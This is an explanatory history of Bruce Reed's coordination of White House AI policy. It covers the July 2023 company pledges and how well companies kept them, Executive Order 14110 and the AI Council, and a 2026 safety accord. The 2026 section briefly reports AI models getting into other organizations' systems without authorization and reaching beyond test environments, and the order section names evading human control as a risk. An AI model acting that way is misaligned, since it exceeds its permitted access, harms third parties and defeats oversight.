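# Bruce Reed and White House AI policy, 2023–2024

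## Reed's post and how the White House took up AI

Bruce Reed was President Joe Biden's Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy from January 2021 to January 2025 and led the White House's work on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023 and 2024. That work produced safety pledges from leading AI companies in July 2023 and Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30 of that year. The order also created a White House AI Council, chaired by Reed.

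Reed's post covered policy of every kind, along with the annual State of the Union address, and AI became a large part of it only in the spring of 2023. His title never mentioned AI, but "AI policy coordinator" and "White House AI Chief" are both fair descriptions of what he did. The second comes from Common Sense Media's press release about his next job, *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025).

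### A post without a department

Since 1994, every White House chief of staff has had at least two deputies. Usually one handles operations (the schedule, travel, the military office) and another handles policy (Cohen and Walcott 2024, *The Office of the Chief of Staff*). The exact title "Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy" dates from April 2006, when George W. Bush's chief of staff, Joshua Bolten, gave it to Joel Kaplan. Bush's press secretary described Kaplan's job as "day-to-day management of the policy process."

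The job description gets little more precise than that, because the duties change with the president and the chief of staff. Under Barack Obama, the policy deputy Mona Sutphen mainly coordinated the White House policy councils and work shared by several agencies. Yet Sutphen also told Cohen that when a new issue came up, "whoever had free hands would deal with it." Reed's title therefore establishes that he worked directly under the chief of staff and close to the process that brings decisions to the President, but not what he did on a given day.

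Tevi Troy, a former senior aide to Bush, explains how White House policy councils work in *How Presidents Use White House Policy Councils to Manage Administration Priorities* (2024). A council brings together the departments with a stake in a question, which can pass through three levels of meeting. Mid-level White House aides and agency officials meet first and send any questions they cannot settle to the deputy secretaries. If the deputies cannot settle a question, it goes to the "principals," meaning cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House aides, with the chief of staff presiding. Only the hardest questions reach the President, in a memo or a meeting. Troy cites a report from the Obama years that 95% of key national security decisions never reached the principals.

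Whoever manages this process decides who is in the room, who drafts the memo and who gets to comment on it before the President reads it. None of that takes a budget. Keith Hennessey, who directed the National Economic Council under Bush, puts the policy deputy among the five most powerful policy-only jobs in the White House, and a notch above three of the other four, since Bush's policy deputy had oversight of them. (He warns that other administrations may work differently, and Sutphen's experience suggests he is right to.)

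A cabinet secretary with tens of thousands of employees goes along with this, according to Hennessey, mostly because of rank and pride. Secretaries took their jobs on the understanding that they would report to the President, and they do not like taking orders from one another. But they will take orders from White House aides "because they perceive those White House staff as speaking for the president." Most big questions also involve several departments, so no single secretary can settle them. In the Bush White House, pension reform involved three departments, and a meeting with the President on it would have included three cabinet secretaries and eleven senior White House aides.

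Brookings' *Cabinet secretaries versus the White House staff* shows how much influence White House staff can have over a cabinet secretary's decisions. Obama meant to leave legal decisions about the Guantánamo detainees to his attorney general, Eric Holder, who decided to try some of the September 11 suspects in a criminal court in New York. Holder had a department, a legal mandate and an explicit promise of independence. But after a political uproar, the White House staff, above all chief of staff Rahm Emanuel, persuaded Obama that the political damage mattered more than Holder's legal judgment.

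The aide has this power, though, only as long as departments believe that the President backs him. He also depends on the departments to carry out policy, which Troy notes is largely their job. A deputy chief of staff can set a deadline for a standard on testing AI systems and settle a quarrel over who writes it, but department staff still have to write it.

In the case of AI, that meant several offices. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), directed by Arati Prabhakar, is the White House science office. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees federal spending and agency management, and in 2023 it was drafting guidance on how agencies should use and buy AI. The National Security Council coordinates foreign and defense policy. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his team worked on AI's cybersecurity risks and sought common norms with the G7 countries.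 The National Economic Council, led by Lael Brainard, coordinates economic policy. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published a framework for managing AI risks on January 26, 2023, according to *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline from CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

Prabhakar, Sullivan, Brainard and Raimondo attended a meeting with the chief executives of four AI companies on May 4, 2023. The White House's readout (2023) also lists Vice President Kamala Harris, the chief of staff Jeff Zients, and Reed. By Hennessey's account of how White Houses work, none of the four could easily have given orders to the other three, but the chief of staff's office could.

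### Reed's earlier work on technology

Before he worked on AI, Reed worked on privacy and social media. From 2015 to 2020 he was a senior adviser on technology policy at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with how children and families use media and technology. There he worked on the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which the organization describes as the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States. Common Sense Media calls him "a lead negotiator" of the law, while the Biden-Harris transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2020) says he helped draft it. The descriptions are compatible, and both come from announcements that he had been hired.

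According to POLITICO's *Bruce Reed, summoner of the techlash* (2021), Reed went to Facebook's headquarters in March 2018 with James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, to talk about privacy and child protection. They had a contentious meeting with Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, and Elliot Schrage, its policy chief. In 2020 Reed and Steyer both contributed to *Which Side of History?*, an anthology on how technology is reshaping democracy. That fall, as Biden prepared to take office, Reed took the lead in choosing the new administration's technology policy appointees. They included several well-known critics of the large technology companies, among them Lina Khan at the Federal Trade Commission.

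Reed's record is in consumer protection and negotiating with big companies. It is not technical, but his job did not require technical expertise. Hennessey observes that generalists can run a policy process, whereas the OSTP director's job is best held by an expert.

The social media background also matched the way the White House came to think about AI. Officials in 2023 were very aware that Washington had failed to regulate social media early. Biden made the comparison when he met eight outside experts, including Steyer, in San Francisco on June 20: "Social media has already shown us the harm that powerful technology can do." The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) includes the *Washington Post* report that quotes him.

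### How AI became a priority in spring 2023

The administration already had an AI policy before 2023. In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page statement of the protections people should have when automated systems affect their lives, including guidelines on personal data and limits on surveillance. The Blueprint called on the government to safeguard rights but contained no specific enforcement actions, as Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023) pointed out. NIST's framework followed in January 2023, and in February Biden signed an order that told federal agencies, among other things, to root out bias in the AI they used.

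None of this bound the companies building the most powerful new systems. For *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report, Diamond spoke to several people who had advised the White House on AI. They thought the Blueprint was an important foundation but had worried that the administration was not paying enough attention to AI.

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, changed that. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who had worked at OSTP until the previous summer, told Diamond that the chatbot spread specialists' concerns to the general public. After that, he said, both Congress and the White House "went into high gear."

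Biden got his own demonstration in the Oval Office. In Diamond's account, an aide asked ChatGPT to summarize a Supreme Court ruling in a dispute between New Jersey and Delaware over rights to the Delaware River, and to turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden, who is from Delaware, had joked to Springsteen, who is from New Jersey, that the ruling gave Delaware a claim to him as well. Zients, Reed and Prabhakar attended the meeting, which also covered AI's possible effects on cybersecurity and jobs.

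Prabhakar later described what seems to be the same session to WIRED. According to Quartz's summary of the interview, Biden and Prabhakar also had the chatbot explain the lawsuit to a first grader and write a legal brief, and Biden saw an AI-generated picture of his dog Commander behind the Oval Office desk.

The date of the demonstration is uncertain, but the evidence places it in late March or early April. Diamond puts it in early April, while Levy's WIRED profile, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024), puts it on a day in March when Prabhakar brought in a laptop. The demonstration came after Biden's Springsteen joke at the National Medal of Arts ceremony, which *Bruce Springsteen, Mindy Kaling and Vera Wang are on Joe Biden's list* (Superville, 2023) dates to March 21. If WIRED is right, the demonstration therefore fell in the last ten days of March. Diamond's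 account slightly favors April, because he has "weeks" passing between the ceremony and the demonstration and was writing within about three months of the event.

The demonstration probably gave Biden a vivid sense of something his staff had already started on. Levy opens with it and goes straight on to the executive order, as if one led to the other. Diamond's account seems more believable. In it, Biden was impressed and told his aides at the end of the meeting that AI should be a top priority, but this had already been clear inside the West Wing for weeks. In public he was still noncommittal. When a reporter asked in early April whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be," according to the transcript of *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*. A month later, when he dropped in on the May 4 meeting, he told the chief executives that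 their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger," the Associated Press reported.

Senior officials met on AI two or three times a week from the spring onward, and the chief of staff's office steered the meetings. AI also came up regularly in the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's closest advisers. *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (Boak, 2023) and the official statement in MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI* also report two or three meetings a week. These reports all appeared around Biden's San Francisco trip and drew on White House officials, so they amount to a single account from the administration. That account is plausible, given how much the White House produced over the following months.

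In the statement that MeriTalk quotes, the White House described the people meeting two or three times a week as "principals." If it used the word in Troy's sense, AI was getting repeated attention at a level that most questions reach only after two lower rounds of meetings have failed to settle them. That is an unusual amount of senior time for a subject that had been marginal six months earlier.

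The officials were listing existing regulations that could apply to AI and looking for gaps that needed new ones. OMB's guidance for agencies was due that summer, and they were preparing further executive orders. They accepted that some problems, including those of the core technology, would need legislation from Congress, but they thought the President could begin without it.

Several people familiar with the work gave Zients much of the credit for its speed. He had become chief of staff in February 2023, just as ChatGPT was becoming popular, and he knew the technology industry well. One senior official described him to Diamond as an "accelerator." Zients said of AI policy, "You've got to measure time in weeks." The same impatience was evident in October, when *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), a report on the executive order, quoted the line "We can't move at a normal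 government pace" in its headline.

Reed is less prominent in the reporting from that spring. He was at the Oval Office demonstration and the May 4 meeting, and he was the policy deputy in the office that steered the work, but the officials who talked to reporters in June singled out his boss, Zients. The description of Reed as the leader of a "government-wide policy effort" on AI comes from Common Sense Media in 2025. Both accounts could be right if Zients set the pace and Reed managed the policy, which is how the two jobs normally divide. By June 2023 the White House already counted "independent commitments from leading AI developers" among its steps on AI, and in May, as MeriTalk reported, it had announced public assessments of existing generative AI systems. Officials told Diamond that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others would probably announce further commitments on privacy and safety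 within a month.

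## The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On May 4, 2023, Harris, Reed and eight other officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House readout, they discussed how open companies should be about their AI systems, how to check that the systems are safe and effective, and how to protect them from attackers. The chief executives agreed only that safeguards needed more work and that they would keep talking. Eleven weeks later, seven companies made pledges on all three subjects.

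In between, the White House held another meeting with the companies, at their request, on cybersecurity threats. It also consulted 20 countries on the pledges, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On July 21 Biden hosted executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, who agreed to eight voluntary commitments.

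Reed's part in this is hard to establish. Other officials did the public work after the May 4 meeting. Zients and Prabhakar spoke about the pledges in July, and Zients and Raimondo hosted a second group of companies in September. Reed was very probably involved in the negotiations, but this is an inference from his job as policy deputy.

### The eight pledges

Some of the pledges are much firmer than others, so the wording matters. In the text that the administration published, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

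1. Red-team their models, which means having people deliberately try to make them fail or do harm, before major public releases. The testers would include independent experts. They would look at biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, control of physical systems, models' ability to copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias.
2. "Work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Each company would set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards.
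3. Protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model). Only staff who needed the weights for their jobs would have access, and each company would run a program to detect insider threats.
4. Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses in AI systems, or add those systems to an existing bounty program.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark or a record of their origin, and build tools that can tell whether a company's own system made a given item.
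6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and suitable and unsuitable uses.
7. Prioritize research on AI's risks to society. Here the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

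An outsider could in principle check whether a company has a bounty program, but it is much less clear how anyone would check whether it has improved privacy.

The fifth pledge also leaves out text, covering only "audio or visual content," although Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* reported that text was included. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the omission a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mostly produced text. His comment appears in CNAS's annotated copy of the announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

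Where the pledges mentioned particular models, the White House limited them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier," and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already on the market. Tim Fist of CNAS pointed out that a company could therefore release a new model as capable as GPT-4 without having to red-team it or publish a report. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

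Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after it launched Apple Intelligence, which brought the total to 16. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the White House changed the scope for the September round, so that the pledges applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Under the July 2023 wording, a company well behind the leaders could have kept releasing models for years without the pledges applying to them.

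### Why the White House chose pledges, and what they lacked

The pledges needed no new law, though the administration also wanted legislation. Zients said it would ask Congress for "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable," according to the law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). But legislation is slow, and Zients concluded from the history of social media that "we've got to move fast." Prabhakar told Axios that the government had no way to tell whether a given AI product was safe, which she called "a bad place to be in."

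The small number of companies also helped, since a voluntary deal with thousands of developers would have been nearly impossible. Fist observed that the seven included most of the companies with the expertise and computing power to build the most advanced systems.

The commitments had obvious gaps when they were announced. Axios found no metrics or benchmarks for judging whether companies had kept them, and the White House could not give a timeline for companies to report their progress or for outsiders to check it. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted that some pledges involved third-party oversight but gave no detail on who would do the auditing. The companies faced no penalty for failure, and they had not agreed on a common set of red-team tests or on how detailed their public reports should be. The pledges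 did not cover disclosure of training data, payment for copyrighted work or the effect of AI on jobs.

Paul Scharre of CNAS found a more technical problem, which he called "a gaping hole." In its announcement, the White House said the companies agreed that model weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered." This wording lets a company publish its weights whenever it chooses, and anyone who downloads them can then remove the safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 that week, and a version without the safeguards appeared online within a day.

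Advocacy groups objected to the voluntary approach. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that "Voluntary commitments are not enough when it comes to Big Tech." She wanted enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators. James Steyer, Reed's former boss at Common Sense Media, said that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge."

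The administration agreed with its critics that binding rules were needed, as Fitzgerald acknowledged in her statement. It had described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations." Prabhakar promised "waves of action," and officials were already drafting the executive order that would require some reporting by AI developers.

This is a good answer to the complaint that pledges are not law, but a weaker one to Axios' warning that they could become an excuse to delay tougher legislation. Officials replied that they were in touch with Congress and that the pledges did not remove the need for a law, but they could not control how Congress would see the pledges. The answer also doesn't address Fist's complaint that companies had no agreed way to prove they had kept their promises. The White House could have asked for a progress report after six months without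 any new legal authority.

### How well the companies kept them

The most thorough evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who split the eight pledges into 30 indicators worded as in the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence by December 31, 2024 that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The 16 companies received 480 scores in total. Two members of the team scored everything separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

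The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had joined only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that made commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%.

The results for individual pledges are more informative:

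- All 16 companies reported what their models could do. This is also advertising, so it would probably have happened anyway.
- Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92.2%, but companies that make no audio or image models got full marks by default. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%.
- Outside reporting of flaws averaged 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, test their models.
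- Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%, with eleven companies on zero. (The paper also gives this figure as 22.9%, which cannot be right. Only five companies scored anything and none scored above 66.7%, so the average could not be higher than about 21%.)

A company could keep a pledge and still score zero if it published no adequate evidence. Only the sixth pledge, on public reporting, committed companies to publishing what they did, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The 17% score is therefore weak evidence of how secure the weights were. The low score on outside reporting is harder to excuse, because people can't submit reports to a bounty program they don't know exists.

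High scores do not show that the pledges changed anything. WilmerHale noted at the time that many AI companies were already red-teaming before July 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies scored well partly because the pledges suited how they already worked. An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, on the pledges' first anniversary, found a similar pattern in the companies' own answers, with more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting.

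### Voluntary agreements return in 2026

The pledges stayed in place after President Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In 2026, Trump's White House began making voluntary agreements of its own. By early August, it had finished a framework under which companies could submit models to the government before release, The Information reported.

A broader agreement followed on September 29, when Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. All except xAI had made the 2023 pledges. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that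 Microsoft and Amazon, two of the first seven companies to make those pledges, attended but did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the accord, whereas the White House had brokered the terms in 2023.

The accord came after a series of security incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The signatories agreed to four layers of checks:

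1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

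The text had no dates, but the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some on December 3. Each company is to set up its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing.

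The 2023 pledges covered far more than the accord, whose four layers include nothing on watermarks, bias, bounties for outsiders or the security of model weights. But the accord is much clearer about who does the checking, and it now has deadlines, so it fills two of the gaps that critics found in 2023 and partly fills a third. The auditor will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," in the words quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, but the company largely decides what is intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed.

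Neither agreement has penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Biden's White House said that AI would require new laws, while the accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Amodei, who attended both the May 2023 meeting and the signing, called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Critics of the accord argued, much as EPIC had three years earlier, that only liability and regulation would protect the public.

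The accord is weaker on openness than the 2023 pledges. In 2023 the companies promised to publish their safety tests, which is largely why Wang and colleagues had anything to score. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Anyone who repeats the scoring in 2027 should be able to find out whether each company hired an auditor on time, but will learn the auditor's findings only if the company publishes them.

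## Executive Order 14110, the AI Council, and Reed's role beside Prabhakar's

On Thursday, October 26, 2023, Biden met his aides in the Oval Office to review the final text of his executive order on AI. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the choice of a new House speaker. He signed the order the following Monday. Unlike the voluntary July pledges, parts of the order were compulsory.

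### Who shaped the order

Before the order was drafted, AI came up at two Cabinet meetings and two meetings of Biden's science advisory council, according to Boak and O'Brien. Biden pushed for labels on AI-generated content and for protection against phone scams that imitate a relative's voice. Labor and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with the harms AI was already causing.

Reed talked to reporters about the order, mostly about how alarmed Biden was, but his share of the drafting is less clear than Elizabeth Kelly's. Kelly worked on technology policy at the National Economic Council until February 2024, when Raimondo named her to run the new US AI Safety Institute. Reed called her "a driving force" behind the order in the Commerce Department's press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The same release credits her more narrowly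 with the order's domestic parts, on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. Press releases about appointments often give generous credit, but this narrower description is specific enough to believe. An administration official also told TIME that she was involved from the beginning.

Barack Obama also helped. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that he met AI executives, congressional leaders, academics and advocates, and discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June. Most of this comes from an Obama aide, though Zients also called Obama's advice "critical." Neither named a provision that Obama had changed, so it is hard to know how much his advice mattered.

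### The reporting rule

Section 4.2 contains the order's main compulsory rule for AI companies. The rule rests on the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. The order's full text is in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The rule covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models," or intended to. These are large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Each company had to tell the government about:

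- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from attackers
- who held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about any problems.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

The Commerce Department was to decide exactly which models and clusters the rule covered. Until it did, the order set its own limits. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations), and a cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at its limit, running at full capacity, would reach the model limit in

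10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it the same cluster would need about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size, which its owner would not have to report, could still train a reportable model in 116 days at full capacity. So neither limit made the other redundant. The cluster limit also applied only to machines in a single data center. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) notes that some developers had begun to train large models across several sites. The model limit would still have applied to those models.

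For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. The cluster in the example would reach that limit in under 17 minutes.

Until NIST published its guidance on red-teaming, the rule required companies to hand over the results of any tests they had already done on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves. It did not clearly require them to run tests, and it did not let the government block a model's release. The leading companies had already promised in July to do such tests, so the order mostly added a duty to share the results.

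Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, made the same point in an interview with Klein (2025), *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He called the sharing of test results the closest the administration came to regulation, and said it really applied only to the top few labs. According to Buchanan, the labs did not know the rule was coming and were not all pleased, but some chief executives estimated that complying took one day of an employee's work.

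### What the order gave Reed and Prabhakar

The order assigned work to posts and did not name the people in them. Reed's post got three jobs.

Reed's largest role under the order was to chair the White House AI Council, which section 12 created to coordinate agencies' work on AI and see that they carried out the order on time. The Council had 28 other named members, including the Secretary of State and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reed could invite the heads of other agencies to participate and could set up subgroups.

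Section 4.8 put Reed and the National Security Adviser jointly in charge of preparing a national security memorandum on AI, which was to cover the military and intelligence uses that the order's rules for other agencies left out. Section 10.2 had Reed convene a task force to speed up and track the hiring of AI specialists across the government.

Executive Order 14110 did not let Reed give orders to cabinet secretaries. Section 13 left the departments' legal powers and OMB's budget role unchanged, and Council members could send someone else to meetings. But the order did make his job as coordinator easier, because it set dozens of deadlines over the President's signature. Reed could ask a department why it was late without first having to show that the work was a priority for Biden.

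The OSTP director, Prabhakar, appears more often in the order than this list might suggest:

| Subject | Reed's post | OSTP director |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI Council (section 12) | Chair | Member |
| National security memorandum (4.8) | Oversees it with the National Security Adviser | No role named |
| Hiring AI specialists (10.2) | Convenes the task force | Decides with OMB which kinds of talent the government needs most; helps coordinate the task force |
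| Agencies' own use of AI (10.1) | No role named | Vice chair of OMB's council; helps OMB with its guidance |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA (4.4) | No role named | Writes the framework |

Much of Prabhakar's work on AI fell outside the order. She was the expert Biden turned to with questions about the technology, and one of the administration's main public voices on it. An engineer and applied physicist, she had run NIST and the Defense Department's advanced research agency, and had worked in Silicon Valley as an executive and venture capitalist.

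In an August 2023 interview with the Associated Press, published in Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, Prabhakar was asked whether AI models could be made explainable. She said they are "black box in nature" and compared them to a medicine she takes every day. She can't predict exactly how it will affect her cells, but clinical trials have made drugs safe enough to use. She thought AI could reach the same point with measures that are imperfect but good enough. She was also frank about the limits of voluntary pledges, some of which the White House had announced a few weeks earlier, saying that market pressure restricts how far companies can go on them, however good their intentions.

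Reed coordinated. Prabhakar advised, but her office, OSTP, also had to carry out some of the work itself, and the DNA framework is the clearest case. Companies sell made-to-order DNA, and someone could order pieces of a dangerous pathogen, perhaps with an AI model's help. OSTP had 180 days to set out how to recognize dangerous sequences and how sellers should check their customers. This also took a fair amount of coordination, since OSTP had to consult eight cabinet-level officials. It finished the framework. Sellers could choose whether to follow it, but from 2025 federal agencies were to require the researchers they funded to buy only from sellers that did.

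Reed and Prabhakar both coordinated AI policy, Reed across the whole government and Prabhakar in a few areas where the technical content mattered most. Prabhakar also advised the President on the science, which was not part of Reed's job.

### What the Council and the agencies got done

Reed convened the Council on January 29, 2024, as the order's 90-day deadlines passed. That day the White House announced that agencies had completed every 90-day action. Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to require developers to report. It had also proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained the most powerful models. Nine agencies had assessed AI's risks to critical infrastructure such as the electric grid. The National Science Foundation had launched a pilot program to give researchers computing power, data and AI models.

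Axios commented that little was known about the substance of the agencies' work. The complaint was fair, because agencies could easily complete many of the tasks without changing anything outside the government. Commerce met its deadline on cloud companies by proposing a rule, which was all the order required. The State Department had 120 days to "consider initiating a rulemaking" on which skills and countries should count under one visa program, and it could comply even if it decided against one.

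By the order's first anniversary the count had passed one hundred actions, all completed "on schedule," according to the White House. Many of these were reports, guidelines and frameworks. Some of the results were more tangible:

- Agencies had hired over 250 AI practitioners.
- The research pilot had given computing power and other resources to more than 150 teams in 34 states. Three months earlier, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), the figure was over 80.
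- Companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly.
- The AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before release under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- OMB had issued binding policies on how agencies use and buy AI. They had to apply safeguards wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety, and appoint chief AI officers.

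These are real activities, but they don't measure safety. The White House did not say how many companies had reported, what Commerce did with the information, or whether any company had changed a model because of it. The order set no hiring target against which to judge the 250 hires. The claim that agencies met every deadline is the White House's own assessment.

The Council showed that the White House could get dozens of agencies to finish work on time, which is unusual. Reed probably deserves some of the credit, since he chaired the Council and its stated purpose was meeting deadlines. But it is unclear from the announcements how often the Council met or what it settled, and agencies might have met many of the deadlines without it.

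The national security memorandum came out on October 24, 2024, almost a year after the order. The order's 270-day deadline, July 26, applied only to sending the President a proposal, so the October release does not contradict the claim that everything was on schedule. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* lists the memorandum's three aims: to keep the United States ahead in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security, and to build international agreement on how to govern it. The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for AI developers and had it test frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The American Institute of Physics notes that this testing was voluntary for the companies.

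Sullivan presented the memorandum at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), he thanked colleagues from the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department for their work on it. He was speaking to a military audience, so his thanks to those groups are weak evidence of who did the work. Still, the evidence for Reed's part in the memorandum is the assignment in section 4.8, which doesn't show how much of the work he did.

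The role of Reed's office in the data-center task force is better documented. On September 12, 2024, Reed, Zients, Sullivan, Brainard and the secretaries of energy and commerce met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the power and permits that AI data centers need. Prabhakar is not on the list of participants. Afterward the White House (2024) launched a task force led by the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the Deputy Chief of Staff's office. The task force was meant to find projects important to national security, give developers a single contact at each agency, and work out where new laws were needed.

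The problem was mostly time. The White House estimated in January 2025 that a new transmission line and a full federal environmental review each take about four years on average. Power projects that came online in 2023 had waited a median of five years after asking to connect to the grid. Data centers' share of US energy use was set to rise from about 4.4% in 2023 to between 7% and 12% by 2028.

The White House reported in its January 2025 assessment that the task force had given companies "tailored guidance on critical projects." In October 2024, the task force also held a meeting on using software to connect clean energy to the grid faster (White House, 2024). In his last week in office, Biden signed a separate order to open selected federal sites to AI data centers, with faster permits and clean power. By then the task force had existed for four months, too little time to build much, so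 its results were advice and preparation.

### The critics and the Andreessen dispute

On the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said there was "a huge gap between goals and reality throughout the EO" (ITIF, *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI*, 2023). He may have meant that agencies could not complete all the tasks the order assigned them, in which case the first year went better than he expected. He may instead have doubted that the tasks would achieve the order's goals, and the White House never published evidence that could prove him wrong about that.

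The Washington Times (2024) reported that Esube Bekele of In-Q-Tel, a taxpayer-funded investment firm, had heard from small companies that feared the reporting requirement would be too much for them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took this much further in July 2024, when he and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. He said the order would create "an OPEC of AI," a cartel of a few large companies. He also said the White House had told the two men it could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. Fortune reported his account, in which he did not name the official involved.

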